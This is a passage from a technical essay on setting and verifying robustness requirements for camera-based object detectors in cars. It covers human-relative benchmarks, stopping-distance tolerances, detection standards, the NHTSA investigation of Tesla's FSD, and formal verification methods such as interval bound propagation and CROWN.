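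None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met either requirement with 95% confidence. The ImageNet models came close, losing about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and some kept their labels slightly more often than required. The CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.8 and 8 points. These losses are averaged over every strength up to the human limit, so they are probably larger near the limit.

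A model can rank very differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model came second of seven in accuracy on a standard benchmark and second on correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation. Its predictions on the compressed images were often correct, but they changed more than the other models' did.

### People and models over the whole range

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiment to 7,718 people, 14 types of image damage and 16 classes of object. Participants again saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Instead of looking for a limit, Shen and colleagues measured the share of correct answers s(v) at each visual change v and averaged it over the whole range:

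R = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv

They then compared each model's curve with the human one. Their human-relative index is 1 minus the ratio of the average human lead to the human average. The lead counts as zero wherever the model does better. Under median blur, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.53 and had an index of 0.635. Since it never beat people in that test, the human average must have been about 0.84.

As Δv increased, people's accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point, which was at a Δv of about 0.8 for noise. This supports the idea of a human limit, because a limit set at a sharp bend in the curve depends less on the choice of statistical test than one set on a steady slope.

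None of the 21 models tested matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Three matched human consistency under Gaussian noise, but that comparison favours the models because a model always gives the same answer to the same image, while the human score compares answers from different people.

At the far end of the range, with Gaussian noise at a Δv above 0.85, the three best models recognised more objects than the participants did. An image can therefore still contain enough information to recognise an object when people no longer can.

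The study also offers a way to run fewer human experiments. People responded almost identically to four kinds of noise, and to five kinds of blur, so one set of human data can serve each group. The models must still be tested on each kind, because at a Δv above 0.8 they handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise, a difference that did not appear in people's results.

In response to the objection that their standard was too hard, Hu and colleagues suggested that training on suitably altered images might allow models to meet it. Shen and colleagues tried this with about 12,000 images and closed part of the gap. The index of the standard ResNet-50 rose from 0.635 to 0.828 under median blur and from 0.521 to 0.690 under frost.

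### From naming a car to finding one

All of these limits come from classification tasks. A typical ImageNet photograph shows one large object, and the participants only had to say whether it was a car. A driver has to notice a pedestrian 38 pixels high somewhere in a street scene. Frost that leaves the large car obvious could hide the pedestrian completely, so we cannot tell from the limit of 0.84 whether people could find pedestrians at 40 m.

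Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to detection by splitting the task in two. People first mark where the objects are and then name objects whose position they are given, with a time limit for each step. The split works because the precision of the whole is a product:

precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification, given the location

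A detector that meets both partial requirements also meets the overall one, because the product cannot fall if neither factor falls when the image changes. However, a detector can meet the overall requirement while failing a partial one. For example, if localisation drops from 0.9 to 0.8 while classification rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the product stays at 0.72. A requirement for pedestrians must also cover recall, which splits in the same way into the share of objects that the detector locates and the share of those that it names correctly.

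Separating localisation from classification can help engineers choose between detectors. Two detectors had the same average precision for people, 0.39, on Pascal VOC. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second may be better for emergency braking, since a car should brake for a person it has located even if it has misclassified them as a cyclist.

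According to the project's page *Human Experiment*, the detection experiments covered only artificial frost and changes in brightness. Setting a human limit for detection in fog or rain would require new experiments, preferably with results reported separately by object size.

Tests with people could also help set the output tolerance. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert gave people detection boxes for a visual task in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024). Badly placed boxes did not significantly affect people's accuracy or their trust in the system, while missing and false boxes affected both. This suggests a loose limit on position and a strict one on lost and new detections when a person uses the boxes. A braking system cannot correct a misplaced box by looking at the picture as a person can, so it may need a tighter limit on position.

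### Changes that Δv cannot measure

VIF compares each patch of the altered image with the patch in the same place in the original. If a lens shifts the whole scene three pixels to the left, the patches no longer match and Δv rises, although a viewer would hardly notice. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to changes that leave objects in place, so Δv provides no limit for lens distortion.

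Other image quality measures have a similar problem. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) explains that the usual measures register any distortion, however small, whereas people notice a shift, rotation or change of scale only above some threshold. The study measured that threshold with human viewers and expressed it in the units of the transformation. An engineer could measure the threshold for lens distortion in the same way, in units of the coefficient k₁, without using Δv.

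Even a good distortion limit based on human sight might not be useful, because people rarely have to give an object's position in metres. Nobody would notice that a picture had been enlarged by 2%, but a focal length error of that size lowered the score of the 3D detector MonoDETR by 40%. A rule based on human sight would require that the enlargement not affect MonoDETR's results, which is impossible without the correct focal length.

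Δv also describes the whole image. The SMIRK pedestrian fills 0.15% of the picture, so a raindrop covering exactly that person would raise Δv by only about 0.002. Δv can also rise when objects remain easy to detect. In *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms*, Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues give the example of lens flare high in the sky, which spoils part of the picture but leaves the car below it easy to detect. They give more weight to regions where objects usually appear. For labelled test images, a simpler solution is to compute VIF only around each labelled object, which its definition allows.

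Sheikh and Bovik's version of VIF also ignores colour, because it uses only brightness. Turning a red traffic light into an equally bright green one would barely change the score, even though people would change their decision at once.

### Is human sight the right standard?

The short viewing time probably makes the limits too lenient. Hu and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and machines fair, since a longer look lets the brain process an image repeatedly. For safety, however, the relevant comparison is with a driver, who usually has more time than that and sees the pedestrian move. With a longer look, or a short video, people would probably recognise objects at a higher Δv, so the detector would have to tolerate larger changes.

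The rule also permits failures caused by a bad camera. Participants judge the same altered image that the model receives, so if the lens is so out of focus that nobody can find the pedestrian in the image, the detector is allowed to miss the pedestrian too. A driver looking through the windscreen would have seen that person clearly. A requirement based on human sight therefore needs either a separate requirement for the camera or an experiment in which people look at the real scene.

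The rule is most doubtful in fog, where people have serious accidents. If drivers fail to see a stationary car in time, a car relying on a detector that does only as well will hit it too. Hu and colleagues can reply that their rule is a minimum and allows stricter requirements. Some fog accidents also have little to do with recognition, because the driver could see the car ahead but was going too fast to stop. Still, the results above a Δv of 0.85 show that a machine can sometimes recognise more than people can, and a requirement set at the human limit would not make detectors do so.

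Image engineers call the smallest change that people can perceive the just noticeable difference. Some researchers apply the idea to neural networks instead of human viewers. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) looks for the largest distortion that keeps a network's output within a set tolerance. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that classifiers can tolerate large distortions. Such thresholds are useful for compressing images that only a machine will process. Using them to set the input range for a detector would be circular, because a weak detector would get an easy requirement.

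The human standard avoids this circularity and doesn't need Δv. For fog, engineers could show people street scenes at known visibilities and record how far away they still find pedestrians. This would give a limit in metres that engineers can check in a road test. The limit would show which pedestrians people can find in a given fog, but not whether a car that detects them at that distance can still stop.

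## Setting the tolerance by stopping distance and safety standards

A car can brake in time for a pedestrian only if it detects that person from further away than its stopping distance. That distance depends on the speed, the road and the car's reaction time, so engineers can use it as a limit that does not depend on the detector or on human eyesight.

### From stopping distance to a detection requirement

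A car travels some way before its brakes act, and then further while it slows down:

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2 · μ · g)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 s, the car travels 6.9 m before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 14.1 m at a friction of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, and 24.6 m at 0.4, a plausible value for a wet road. The total stopping distances are 21 m and 31.5 m. A car that starts to react 21 m from a pedestrian stops just in time on the dry road, but on the wet road it hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h.

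Rain therefore means the car has to detect pedestrians from farther away, even though it also reduces the car's detection range. Fog causes the same problem if the road is damp. In fog with a visibility of 60 m, a pedestrian 21 m away keeps 35% of the clear-air contrast, and one 31.5 m away keeps 21%. A fog test for damp roads is too easy if it places the pedestrian at the dry-road stopping distance.

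Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h in fog with a visibility of at least 60 m, on roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.4. The input range then includes every pedestrian up to 31.5 m away. At that distance, an adult 1.7 m tall is 48 pixels high in the SMIRK camera's image. The output tolerance requires the detector to produce a box above the confidence threshold for each of these pedestrians early enough for the car to stop.

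The same calculation shows how much detection distance other errors add. If the car may overestimate a pedestrian's distance by 2 m, it may brake 2 m too late, so the required detection distance grows by 2 m. If the braking system waits for five detections in a row from a camera that takes 20 images per second, it waits 0.2 s after the first detection, and at 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 m in that time.

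No detector can work in some combinations of speed and weather. At 100 km/h on the wet road, the stopping distance is 112 m, and at that distance a pedestrian in this fog would have 0.4% of their original contrast. In such cases, the requirement has to limit the speed.

### Equal accuracy, unequal safety

Average precision treats every image separately, so it cannot distinguish a detector that occasionally misses a pedestrian from one that misses the same pedestrian many times in a row. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h on the wet road and takes 50 images, the first from 40 m away. Two detectors each find the pedestrian in 35 images, with the same confidence scores and no false alarms, so they have the same average precision.

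The first detector finds the pedestrian in the first image, and its 15 misses are spread over the whole approach. Software that follows objects from image to image can fill in these missed detections. The second detector misses the pedestrian in the first 15 images, which span 0.75 s. By then the car is 29.6 m from the pedestrian, less than its stopping distance, and it hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h.

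The score also doesn't account for where an object is. A missed car counts the same whether it is parked across the street or broken down in the lane ahead, and whether it is 30 m or 150 m away. To be useful for safety, a test has to follow each relevant object through the whole approach and record when detection becomes reliable.

### A stopping-distance test for stop signs

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They ran five detectors on the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. The detectors' mean confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign and stay at or above 0.75 afterwards. Any detector's confidence below 0.20 counted as zero.

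The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain and fog with different positions of the sun and four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including altered signs. A significant portion of the scenarios passed. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. The following failures show how late the detectors could be:

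| Scenario | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | Negligible | About 12.5 m |
| Night with rain and fog, same ambulance | Negligible | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog, low sun, tree in front of the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |

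In the first two rows, the ambulance causes most of the delay and the rain adds only about 2 m, so these cases reflect the effect of hidden signs more than that of weather. In the last row, the confidence passed 0.75 at 19.55 m, then dropped and fluctuated until the car was about 8 m away. A test that stopped at the first confident detection would have missed the drop and fluctuation.

The criterion is too lenient for rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 25.84 m on dry asphalt, with a friction of 0.75 and a reaction time of 1 s, and 50.72 m on wet asphalt, with a friction of 0.25. But they used a limit of 25.55 m for every scenario, including those with rain and puddles. A car that recognised the stop sign from exactly that distance on their wet road would pass it at about 40 km/h. A friction of 0.75 also implies braking at 7.4 m/s², which is an emergency stop, although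 they describe the calculation as one for a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would have to recognise the sign from 43 m away even on a dry road.

Averaging confidence scores across five detectors also causes problems. If four of them have a confidence of 0.90 and the fifth misses the sign, the mean is 0.72 and the test fails, although a car using any of those four might have stopped. The scores are also not directly comparable, because some detectors are much better calibrated than others. A manufacturer would have to apply the criterion to the detector and threshold in its own car.

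The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person partly hiding the sign. At 10 mph, mean confidence stayed high from 28 m to 12 m, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, no detector found the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m, and mean confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. These drives confirm that confidence can rise late or collapse in a real car. The team did not test fog or rain on these drives, and the simulator's weather settings are percentages without physical units, so the results can't be used to set a minimum visibility.

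### Perception Characteristics Distance

Instead of fixing a distance and asking whether a detector passes, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measure how far away its results remain reliable. For each image, they multiply the IoU of the detected box by its confidence to get a quality score y. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance x at which this score is likely enough to be good enough:

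PCD = max{ x : P(y > y_min) > p_min }

The user chooses the quality threshold y_min and the probability threshold p_min. To estimate the probability, the program fits a smooth curve of score against distance. It then divides the distances into sections with a similar spread of scores and assumes a bell-shaped distribution around the curve.

Suppose that at 40 m the score averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it exceeds 0.5 with a probability of 69%. If y_min is 0.5, the detector is reliable at 40 m when p_min is 0.5, but not when p_min is 0.9. Jiang and colleagues also average the PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds.

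They tested five detectors on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track where towers spray artificial rain. A car filmed a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian from distances between 4 and 250 m. The detectors had no additional training on images from the track. The table gives the average PCD for the saloon, in metres:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
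| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR was the best detector on a clear day and the worst on a rainy night, and GLIP was the reverse. By day, rain shortened Grounding DINO's distance by 7% and Deformable DETR's by 45%. The team did not film on a dry night, so the loss at night could come mostly from darkness.

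On the rainy night, DyHead had a slightly higher mAP than GLIP (14.4 compared with 13.3) but a much shorter average PCD (21.5 m compared with 37.3 m). If these averages were reliable detection distances, a car could drive at 40 km/h with DyHead and 55 km/h with GLIP on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. An engineer should use the PCD at chosen thresholds for this calculation, because the average mixes strict and lax thresholds.

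The results for the pedestrian are less consistent. GLIP's average PCD was 27.4 m on the clear day and 34.5 m on the rainy day. Rain is unlikely to have improved detection, so a single dummy on a single track may not be enough to measure differences of this size. An engineer also cannot tie these distances to a particular rain rate, because the main text of *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives 64 mm/h, while the supplement describes nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h.

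When p_min is 0.5, the spread of the scores has no effect, because half of a bell curve lies above its mean. Below 0.5, an erratic detector can count as reliable when a steady one with the same average does not. For example, if two detectors both average 0.25 at some distance and y_min is 0.3, a steady one with a standard deviation of 0.02 exceeds 0.3 in 0.6% of images, and an erratic one with a standard deviation of 0.2 exceeds it in 40%. Only the erratic detector then counts as reliable with p_min at 0.3.

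Jiang and colleagues recommend low values for both thresholds, about 0.1 to 0.3, in emergency braking for pedestrians, because early detection matters more there than precision. A low y_min makes sense, since a rough box is enough to start braking. A low p_min is harder to defend. A detector that succeeds in 30% of images would have an 83% chance of finding the pedestrian at least once in five images if its errors were independent, but misses often come in runs, which lowers that probability. The car may also need more than one detection before it brakes.

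The formula also gives the greatest distance that meets the condition, even if the detector fails at shorter distances. A detector that is reliable at 40 m but not between 20 and 30 m would get a PCD of at least 40 m. For a safety limit, the condition should hold at every distance up to the PCD.

### What the standards require

The main international standards describe how to set a tolerance but leave the numbers to the manufacturer. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a braking system fails to detect a pedestrian in fog. Manufacturers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and show that the car meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI in road vehicles and has manufacturers derive safety requirements for an AI component from those for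 the whole system. Neither document sets a minimum visibility, a rain rate or a permitted share of missed pedestrians.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Its second part, on formal proof methods, treats stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same while its input varies over a given domain. The user has to choose that domain and the permitted change.

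The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar definition in its guidance on machine learning. A trained model f is stable if

‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here δ limits the change in the input and ε limits the change in the output, so the formula contains both parts of a tolerance criterion. EASA gives no general values for them. To apply the formula to changed weather or lens distortion, engineers would have to replace pixel differences with a better measure of severity, and shift the expected bounding boxes to match any objects that the lens shifts in the image.

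It is reasonable for a general standard to leave out a detection distance. A delivery robot at walking pace can stop in about a metre, while a car on a motorway needs more than a hundred. Rules for a particular driving function can be more specific. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed:

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Stopping distance at friction 0.7 | Stopping distance at friction 0.4 |
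|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 29 m | 44 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 70 m | 112 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 113 m | 184 m |

The last two columns again assume a reaction time of 0.5 s. At 60 km/h, the required range is enough to stop even on the wet road, but at 100 and 130 km/h it is enough only on the dry road. When conditions prevent a car from achieving the minimum range, the regulation requires measures such as a lower speed. It does not specify the fog density at which the car must still achieve 46 m.

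Tests of automatic emergency braking have mostly avoided bad weather. UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in passenger cars and vans, specifies a dry road and enough visibility to see the target throughout the test. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, tested pedestrian detection in daylight and darkness in its protocols up to 2025, but required a dry track, no rain or snow, and visibility of more than 1 km. A good result in these tests therefore does not show that a car can stop for a pedestrian in fog.

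### The US investigation into Tesla

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means the agency has found enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA has not yet found that the cars are defective.

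NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla has developed an update to its detection of poor visibility, which by its own analysis might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that about 3.2 million vehicles are under investigation and that the case was ongoing in October 2026.

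In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for figures very close to a tolerance criterion. Its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requests the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, warn the driver and switch itself off.

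The letter's definition of reduced visibility is partly circular. It covers conditions that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead and that the car cannot clear away (as wipers do with rain). The same fog could therefore count as reduced visibility for one car and not for another. The definition suits an investigation into whether a system detects its own limits, but not a performance requirement.

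### Slowing down instead of tolerating more

A detector does not have to work in every fog if the car can recognise fog that is too thick and respond safely. The set of conditions in which a system may drive is called its operational design domain. For weather, this domain should be defined in the same physical units as the input range, because verbal descriptions are too imprecise. For example, UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency services describes its Cybercab robotaxi as operating in "moderate rain, fog, or snow".

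Leaving the permitted range need not mean stopping at once. A car can reduce its speed until its stopping distance is shorter than its reliable detection distance d. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = μg · (√(t² + 2d / (μg)) − t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the highest speeds are:

| Reliable detection distance | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 73 km/h | 57 km/h |
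| 20 m | 49 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 26 km/h |

Halving the detection distance reduces the permitted speed by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A moderate reduction in speed can therefore make up for a large loss of detection range. The limits apply to stationary obstacles and leave no safety margin. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car may appear well inside the stopping distance even in clear weather.

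The car still needs a way to detect that its detection distance has shrunk, and a detector's output may not reveal this. An empty list of detections could mean an empty road or fog that hides everything. Disagreement between several detectors is a useful warning, but it fails when all of them miss the same object. In the 25 mph drive by Vassilev and colleagues, the five detectors agreed almost perfectly while none could find the sign. A car therefore needs some other evidence of visibility, such as the contrast of road markings at known distances or readings from a sensor that does not depend on the camera.

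Autonomous Vehicle International reports a closed-track test in which the American Automobile Association sprayed water at the windscreen cameras of moving production cars. The cars hit a stationary vehicle target in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and none warned that its performance had suffered.

A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. A driver who needs 2 s to react covers 28 m at 50 km/h before braking, which brings the total stopping distance on the wet road to 52 m. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 s when an automated system disengages, during which the car would travel 111 m at the same speed. If the car can detect obstacles only 20 m ahead, it has to start slowing down without waiting for the driver.

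The program that monitors visibility needs its own tolerance, because a late reaction lets the car enter thick fog too fast, while an overly sensitive program makes it brake for harmless mist, and it may be hit from behind. Engineers can work backwards from the stopping distance to set this tolerance. Suppose the detector meets its output tolerance at 31.5 m in visibility as low as 60 m, and the monitor can overestimate visibility by 20%. The car must then start slowing from 50 km/h when the monitor reads 72 m. It needs a further margin if the fog thickens faster than the car can slow down.

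## Proving that a detector holds over a whole range of changes

A tolerance criterion applies to every strength in the input range, but testing checks only some of them. A step-by-step search can miss a failure between two steps. If 3,000 randomly chosen strengths all pass, the share of failing strengths is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a narrow band of failures may remain. When a change affects each pixel separately, sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images, because a 90 × 90 image in which every pixel can be slightly lighter or slightly darker has 2^8,100 versions.

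Formal verification uses the network's weights to calculate a region that contains every output the detector can produce for inputs in the range. If the whole region is within the output tolerance, the detector meets the tolerance at every strength of the change in that range, including untested ones. If part of the region falls outside the tolerance, the result is inconclusive, because the region usually includes outputs the detector can't produce. Each proof covers only one photograph, so an engineer has to repeat it for every image in the test set.

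### Intervals instead of pixels

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel value with a lower and an upper limit and calculates limits for every later value in the network. Many layers compute weighted sums, z = Wx + b. The lowest sum combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights:

z_low = W⁺ · x_low + W⁻ · x_high + b

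z_high = W⁺ · x_high + W⁻ · x_low + b

W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ holds the negative ones. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the layer computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. The result lies between 0.4 and 1.1. Many networks next apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The verifier applies the ReLU to both limits.

IBP is fast, but it ignores the relations between pixels. If two pixels have values of 0.6 and 0.4 and the whole image brightens by up to 0.1, their difference stays 0.2. IBP treats the pixels as independent, so it allows any difference from 0.1 to 0.3. Such errors grow from layer to layer.

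A slower method, CROWN, expresses the limits as linear formulas in the inputs, so the shared brightening cancels out. A version called α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of these formulas. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), it gives the tightest limits of any method that may end without an answer. Complete verifiers keep splitting the problem into smaller cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

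### The lowest possible IoU

For a detector, these methods produce an interval for each edge of the box. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, showed how to turn the four intervals into a guaranteed minimum IoU with the ground truth. IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position, in either direction, so the lowest value occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 combinations to check.

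Take the pedestrian from the SMIRK example, 14 pixels wide and 38 high, and suppose the verifier has shown that each edge stays within 2 pixels of its true position. The worst of the 16 boxes is the smallest, at 10 by 34 pixels:

lowest IoU = (10 × 34) / (14 × 38) = 340 / 532 = 0.64

This proves that the box passes an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the edges can move by 3 pixels, the smallest possible box is 8 by 32 pixels and has an IoU of 0.48, so the proof fails.

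A simpler calculation sets separate limits on the overlap and on the area of the predicted box. For edges within 2 pixels, it combines the smallest overlap, 340, with the largest box area, 18 × 42 = 756, and gives 340 / (532 + 756 − 340) = 0.36. This value is too low because no single box has both that overlap and that area, so the simpler method fails to give a proof in a case where the exact method does.

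Cohen and colleagues tested both calculations on two small networks, with three and five layers of weights before the output layer. One locates a handwritten digit in a 90 × 90 image. The other locates the runway in 256 × 256 synthetic images of an approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport. Each network puts out exactly one box. The table gives the share of runway images for which CROWN and each calculation proved an IoU of at least 0.5:

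| Change | Size | Simpler IoU limit | Exact IoU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

Neither calculation verified any boxes when interval bound propagation alone was used to bound the network's outputs. The exact IoU limit took longer to compute than the simpler one, but both took negligible time compared with bounding the network.

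These proofs cover only tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.008 is about 2 of the usual 256 steps, which nobody would notice. The proofs cover much larger changes in brightness than in noise, because a brightness change is one number for the whole image, while noise can change each pixel separately.

The runway network was least stable when the aircraft was far away. For one image, a brightness change of only 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. A landing system may pass the detected box to a second network that finds the runway's corners. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with published proofs for such a network. The detector held on all test images for noise up to 0.0002, but the corner network held only up to 0.00000001, which limits the combined system to that lower level.

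### Why detectors are harder than classifiers

A classifier outputs one score per class, and the verifier only has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score. A detector outputs many boxes, and a change in the image can alter which of them survive. Suppose two boxes cover the same pedestrian, one with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 and the other between 0.7 and 0.9. Non-maximum suppression could remove either box, so the verifier has to check both cases. Ten such pairs give 1,024 combinations to check.

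*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector used as a test problem in an annual contest for verification programs. The detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and images of only 52 × 52 pixels, but it still outputs 845 boxes. The contest avoids non-maximum suppression by using a weaker criterion, under which a detector passes if at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence, regardless of the number of false alarms.

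*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) reports results for this problem on a network with 167,000 neurons. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, easily proved 348 cases. Of the 116 harder cases, it proved 48 and reached the five-minute time limit on the rest. A method that also uses the required output to tighten the bounds on values inside the network proved more, usually in less time.

Developers can also train a detector so that its intervals stay narrow. According to *LipSSD* (2026), Nirala and Sarkar used IBP to train and certify a YOLOv2-based runway detector on 128 × 128 pixel image crops.

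Current methods give larger detectors only a weaker guarantee. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* estimates the range of a network's outputs under random image changes, then formally verifies non-maximum suppression within that range. This works for YOLO models of practical size and addresses objects disappearing from the detections, the failure that matters most for braking. But the range is a statistical estimate, so rare changes may still make an object disappear.

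### Fog and rotation as one parameter

Giving each pixel its own independent brightness interval describes fog poorly. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's coat and the wall have brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.5 without fog, and both are treated as 50 m away. As visibility falls from 200 to 100 m, the coat brightens from 0.47 to 0.64 and the wall from 0.66 to 0.73. The wall is at least 0.09 brighter than the coat at every visibility in this range. If the verifier lets the two brightnesses vary independently, the difference can shrink to less than 0.02, and the verifier has to prove that the detector finds a pedestrian who is almost invisible against the wall.

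The remedy is to express every pixel's brightness as a function of the same fog attenuation coefficient β. By Koschmieder's law, a pixel at distance d has brightness A + (J − A) · exp(−β · d), which is a smooth curve in β. For the coat, a straight line between the two end values stays below this curve, and the tangent at the middle stays above it. These two lines are at most 0.02 apart, whereas the plain interval was 0.17 wide. A verifier such as CROWN can propagate these linear bounds through the network.

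DeepG, a program from 2019, finds lines of this kind for geometric changes, where the curves are less regular. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works for a rotation by an angle θ:

1. It rotates the image by a few sample angles and fits a line A·θ + B just below each pixel's sampled values, and another just above them.
2. It calculates how fast the gap between the line and the pixel's true value can change with the angle. This maximum rate is called a Lipschitz constant.
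3. It shifts the line far enough to be safe between the samples as well. If the samples are 0.1° apart and the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree, a shift of 0.01 is enough.

Fog changes a pixel gradually, but rotation can turn it from dark to light as soon as an edge passes over it. One line then fits only a short range of angles, so the verifier cuts the range into pieces and proves each one. Super-DeepG, the 2026 version, replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. These are results for image classifiers:

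| Images | Rotation | Size of pieces | Images proven | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.9 s |
| TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs) | ±5° | 0.02° | 18% | – | 3.7 s |

The MNIST result is the best possible, since the network misclassifies the other 2% even without rotation. With 6° pieces instead of 1° pieces, the proven share drops to 86%.

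*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster verifier, which was the first to verify a driving network against geometric changes. It works best on networks trained for it. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which had no such training, it never verified more than 23% of the images, even when the range was split into pieces of 0.000002°.

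A proof covers a whole range of changes only if it covers every piece of that range. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of ±40° into 200 pieces and proved 82.1% of the pieces, but proved the whole range for only 15% of the images. An engineer can still use the pieces to set a tolerance by starting at zero and counting outwards to the first unproven piece, which gives a guaranteed counterpart to the first failure coefficient.

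### Lens distortion

The same approach could cover radial distortion, because a known formula links each pixel's position to k₁. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, raising k₁ by 0.01 moves a point at r = 0.8 by about 5 pixels, more than enough to carry an edge across a pixel. The verifier must split this range of k₁ into about 50 pieces to keep the movement within each piece to a tenth of a pixel. If k₂ also varies and needs 50 pieces, the verifier must check 2,500 combinations.

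Changing the lens distortion coefficient k₁ also moves the ground-truth box. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 method keeps that box fixed, which is right for fog but wrong for k₁. Within one small piece of the k₁ range, however, the box's edges move by only a fraction of a pixel, and the verifier could give them their own intervals.

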